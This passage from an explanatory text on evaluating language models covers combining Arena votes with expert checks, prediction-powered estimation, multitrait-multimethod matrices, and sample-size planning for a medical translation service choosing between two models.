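An equal-weight average of votes and the satisfaction rating gives an R² of 0.238, which is lower than that of votes alone. Averaging votes with the correctness check instead gives 0.368, almost as high as with the best possible weights.

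A signal can also improve a prediction when it doesn't predict the outcome on its own. If an answer's length is uncorrelated with the outcome but correlates 0.3 with votes, adding length to votes raises R² from 0.25 to 0.25/0.91, or about 0.275. Length helps because the evaluator can use it to subtract the part of the vote that reflects a preference for long answers, much as Arena's style adjustment does.

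These calculations assume that the evaluator knows the correlations. With outcomes for only ten models, even a worthless signal would seem to raise R² by about 0.08 by chance. It is safer to estimate the weights from hundreds of individual answers and test them on answers not used to set them.

### Two qualities measured in two ways

A signal with a different name may not add new information. People may answer a survey question about accuracy from the same overall impression that guides their vote. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check for this overlap, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. Researchers measure at least two qualities, each by at least two methods, and compare the correlations among all the measurements.

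For example, researchers might study the correctness and clarity of answers to science questions. They ask voters which answer is more correct and, separately, which is clearer. They also have experts look for errors and give readers a short quiz to see what they understood. These are invented results:

| | Votes: correctness | Votes: clarity | Expert check: correctness | Quiz: clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
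| Votes: correctness | (0.90) | | | |
| Votes: clarity | 0.75 | (0.90) | | |
| Expert check: correctness | 0.35 | 0.20 | (0.95) | |
| Quiz: clarity | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.25 | (0.85) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities. If voters could judge correctness, their votes on it should agree closely with the experts' check, but the correlation is only 0.35. Votes on correctness correlate at 0.75 with votes on clarity, so voters who try to judge correctness are mostly reporting how clear the answer seemed. Their votes on clarity are more trustworthy, since they correlate at 0.60 with the quiz and only 0.20 with the experts' check.

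The voters on DSArena, who often gave accuracy as their reason, may have had this problem. If so, adding a question about accuracy to the voting page would produce answers with much the same errors as the votes.

The matrix works only if the methods really are different. If the experts also favoured long answers, their check would agree with the votes partly because of that shared bias, and the votes would look more valid than they are.

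### Correcting many cheap scores with a few expensive ones

An evaluator can get more from a small number of expensive expert checks by combining them with cheap automatic scores. Suppose a program scores two translation systems on 5,000 texts, and system A leads by 4 points. On 200 other texts, chosen at random, A leads by 1 point in the experts' judgments and by 3 in the program's scores.

The program exaggerates A's lead by 2 points on the texts that the experts judged, so the evaluator subtracts 2 from 4 and estimates a lead of 2. This is higher than the experts' own figure because the program's scores suggest that the 200 texts happened to suit A less well than the rest. The general formula is

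estimate = experts' lead on the sample + λ × (program's lead on the other texts − program's lead on the sample)

With λ = 1 this gives 1 + (4 − 3) = 2, and with λ = 0 the program's scores have no effect. The more closely the program's scores follow the experts' from text to text, the larger the best λ is. Statisticians call this method *prediction-powered* estimation. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average even if the program is badly biased.

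When there are far more automatic scores than expert ones, *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of expert judgements needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between the two kinds of score. A correlation of 0.3 reduces the number by about 9%, and a correlation of 0.7 reduces it by about half. When the aim is to compare two systems, the relevant correlation is between the difference in the systems' expert scores on each text and the difference in their automatic scores.

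These correlations tend to be low. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested 25 to 35 automatic metrics on each of six datasets from the WMT translation evaluations of 2022 to 2024. The best metric for each dataset would save only 9% to 19% of the human judgements. A metric can rank whole systems well and still save little. In the Chinese–English data, one metric's average scores for the systems correlated 0.98 with the experts', but it would save only 6% of their work.

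The correction is still worth making, because uncorrected scores can have narrow confidence intervals that miss the true value. When Gao and colleagues used GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, without human judgements, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. With the correction, the intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human judgements alone.

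*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues) had earlier applied the idea to votes. The study ranked 12 models from Chatbot Arena using GPT-4's preferences, with and without a correction based on 990 human votes, and compared the results with a ranking from 6,336 human votes. Using GPT-4's preferences alone changed the most likely position of 7 of the 12 models, including the top two. With the correction, 3 of the 12 differed. Adding preferences from GPT-4 or Claude 3 improved on using the 990 human votes alone, but adding those from the weaker GPT-3.5 did not.

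An evaluator can get much of the same benefit more simply by using the automatic scores to choose which answers people judge. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted answers into ten bands by automatic score, sampled from each band in proportion to its size, and averaged the human judgements. On three sets of preference data, this cut the squared error by 7% to 38% compared with sampling without bands. Adding the best possible linear correction afterwards reduced the error by only another 1% to 5% on these datasets and a fourth, about whether cited evidence supports an answer.

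Collecting fewer human judgements on answers that the program rates with high confidence can increase the error, as it did for one question-answering system in the fourth dataset. The program rated the answers in its top band as almost certain to have support, but people found support for only 77% of them. Moving 20 of that band's 25 human judgements elsewhere helped raise the squared error by 72%.

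### When the correction fails

Prediction-powered estimation removes only the program's bias relative to the expensive measure. Chatzi and colleagues used human votes to correct GPT-4's preferences, so any mistake that voters share would remain in the corrected ranking. To measure usefulness, an evaluator needs the small sample used for the correction to consist of expert checks or outcomes.

The small sample must also represent the rest. If a translation company sends experts only its short messages, the correction will be wrong for long ones. The company also cannot reuse last year's correction for a new system, especially if the system's developers used a similar metric in training, as Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers did.

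Very small samples produce too many false positives. In simulations by Gao and colleagues with 20 human judgements, the standard test wrongly found one of two equal systems better in up to 12.3% of cases, instead of the intended 5%. The test has to estimate how closely the program's judgements match people's, and 20 human judgements are too few to do that well. A permutation test kept the rate close to 5%. It randomly reverses the differences between the systems many times to show what chance alone would produce.

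Voting sites choose which models to compare based partly on earlier votes, and Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* that this invalidates the standard correction. Pairs compared more often have more influence on the scores. If the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't fit the votes exactly, as Bakshi and colleagues found, a different choice of pairs can produce a different ranking, however many votes the site collects.

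To correct for showing some pairs more often than others, the site can divide each vote by the probability that it would show that pair. A vote on a pair with a 2% chance then counts five times as much as a vote on a pair with a 10% chance. The site must still show every pair occasionally, because weighting can't replace missing comparisons. Using scarce votes better would help reduce uncertainty in the rankings. In October 2026, the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard had a range of possible ranks from 1 to 29.

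### What to add for each task

The most useful addition to votes depends on what voters can't see:

| Task | What a voter can see | What stays hidden | Signal that best covers the gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Tone, flow, facts about her own life | How the intended readers will react | Blind judgements by people like those readers | Moderate: several readers per text, because tastes differ |
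| Advice | Clarity, warmth, obvious bad ideas | Whether following it helps | A follow-up weeks later, with people randomly assigned to models | High: weeks of waiting and often over a thousand people |
| Mathematics and code | Layout, explanation, whether a program starts | Wrong results, rare bugs, security holes | Answer keys and automatic tests, plus expert review of risky code | Low per answer once the tests exist, high for expert review |
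| Translation | Fluency | Changes of meaning | Professionals who compare the translation with the source | Moderate: about a minute or more of skilled work per passage |
| Retrieval | Style, number of links, gaps that the other answer fills | Unsupported claims, outdated pages, facts missing from both answers | Checks of citation support and a list of vital facts | Moderate to high: often ten or more links per answer, and a new list for each question |

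The best signal can depend on what the person wants from the model. For a student who wants to learn algebra, a later test taken without the model is a better signal than checking the model's answers against an answer key. The choice also depends on cost. A company that can't afford to follow up with people who take its chatbot's advice could have experts look for harmful suggestions, which would catch some bad advice but wouldn't show that the rest helps.

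### Choosing a model for a translation service

Suppose a company translates messages from German clinics for patients who read only English. It is choosing between two models, and model A leads model B by 20 points on Arena. The sample sizes below depend on assumptions that the company should check in a small pilot.

Arena votes are consistent enough to put both models near the top, so the company can use Arena to draw up its shortlist. But model A's 20-point lead means it should win only about 53% of the votes between the two, and those votes cover many kinds of task, from poems to programming. The company therefore should not use the lead to choose between them.

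The patients can't see whether a translation changed the meaning (premise 2), so the company hires professional translators. They see the German message with both translations, in random order and without the models' names, and mark errors using MQM. The number of messages needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference is

n = (2.8 × standard deviation of the difference / smallest difference that matters)²

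If the difference between the two penalties has a standard deviation of 5 points per message, and the company wants to detect an average difference of half a point, it needs (2.8 × 5/0.5)², or 784 messages. Having the translators judge both models on the same messages is important because using different texts for the two systems raised the variance by 128% on average in the English–German data that Gao and colleagues studied. With that increase, the company would need about 1,800 messages for each model.

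An automatic metric can reduce the work a little. If the company has both models translate another 20,000 messages, and the differences the metric finds between the models correlate at 0.4 with those the translators find, it needs only about 660 judged messages. At four minutes a message, that is 44 hours of skilled work instead of 52. One translator is enough for most messages, because judging a new message usually improves the estimate of the average more than getting a second opinion on an old one.

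The messages should be a random sample from the company's own records, so that they represent its work (premise 3), and personal details should be removed. If a third of the company's messages concern medication, about a third of the sample will too.

It still isn't clear that patients will do the right thing after reading the better translation (premise 4). The company could randomly assign each English speaker to read translations from one model, then ask what they would do, such as when they would take the tablets. Detecting a drop in correct answers from 95% to 90% would take about 430 people per model if each person reads one message. Participants would be answering a question rather than taking real tablets, but the test would show whether the errors that translators mark cause readers to make mistakes.

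Rare, dangerous errors need separate checks. If the translators find no dangerous mistakes in 660 messages, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 450 in every 100,000. The company could have a program check every outgoing message for changed numbers and drug names, and have a person review the ones it flags. The program might miss a change from "after meals" to "before meals", so a translator should also check a random sample of medication messages after the service opens.

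Readers' votes become useful again if the two models do about equally well on errors and actions. English-speaking patients can then say which accurate translation they find easier to read. About 550 votes that pick a winner would give an 80% chance of detecting a 56% preference for one model.

### When people need a single score

Any choice between models involves a trade-off. A table with four measures doesn't show which model to choose, so it may not help a manager who has to sign one contract, and readers will often combine the measures into a total in their heads. The weights in a single score also set a trade-off, and whoever publishes the score should state them so that others can change them.

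Suppose model A scores 80 for accuracy and 90 for readability, and model B scores 88 and 78. With equal weights, A wins by 85 to 83. If accuracy counts for 70%, B wins by 85 to 83. The two models tie when accuracy counts for 60%, so to choose between them, a user only needs to know whether she would give accuracy more or less weight than that.

Arena's overall vote score also has weights, which come from the mix of tasks its visitors bring and weren't chosen to suit a clinic or a law firm. Arena's ranking of agents weights its four signals equally, which is easy to understand but doesn't guarantee that each has equal influence. If models differ by 20 points on praise and by only 2 on recovering from failed commands, praise will almost entirely determine the ranking. Putting the signals on a common scale first would prevent this, but it would also magnify differences that may be too small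 to matter.

With a weighted average, good style can also make up for dangerous errors. The translation company can avoid this by first rejecting any model whose rate of dangerous errors exceeds a set maximum, then using the weighted average to compare the rest.
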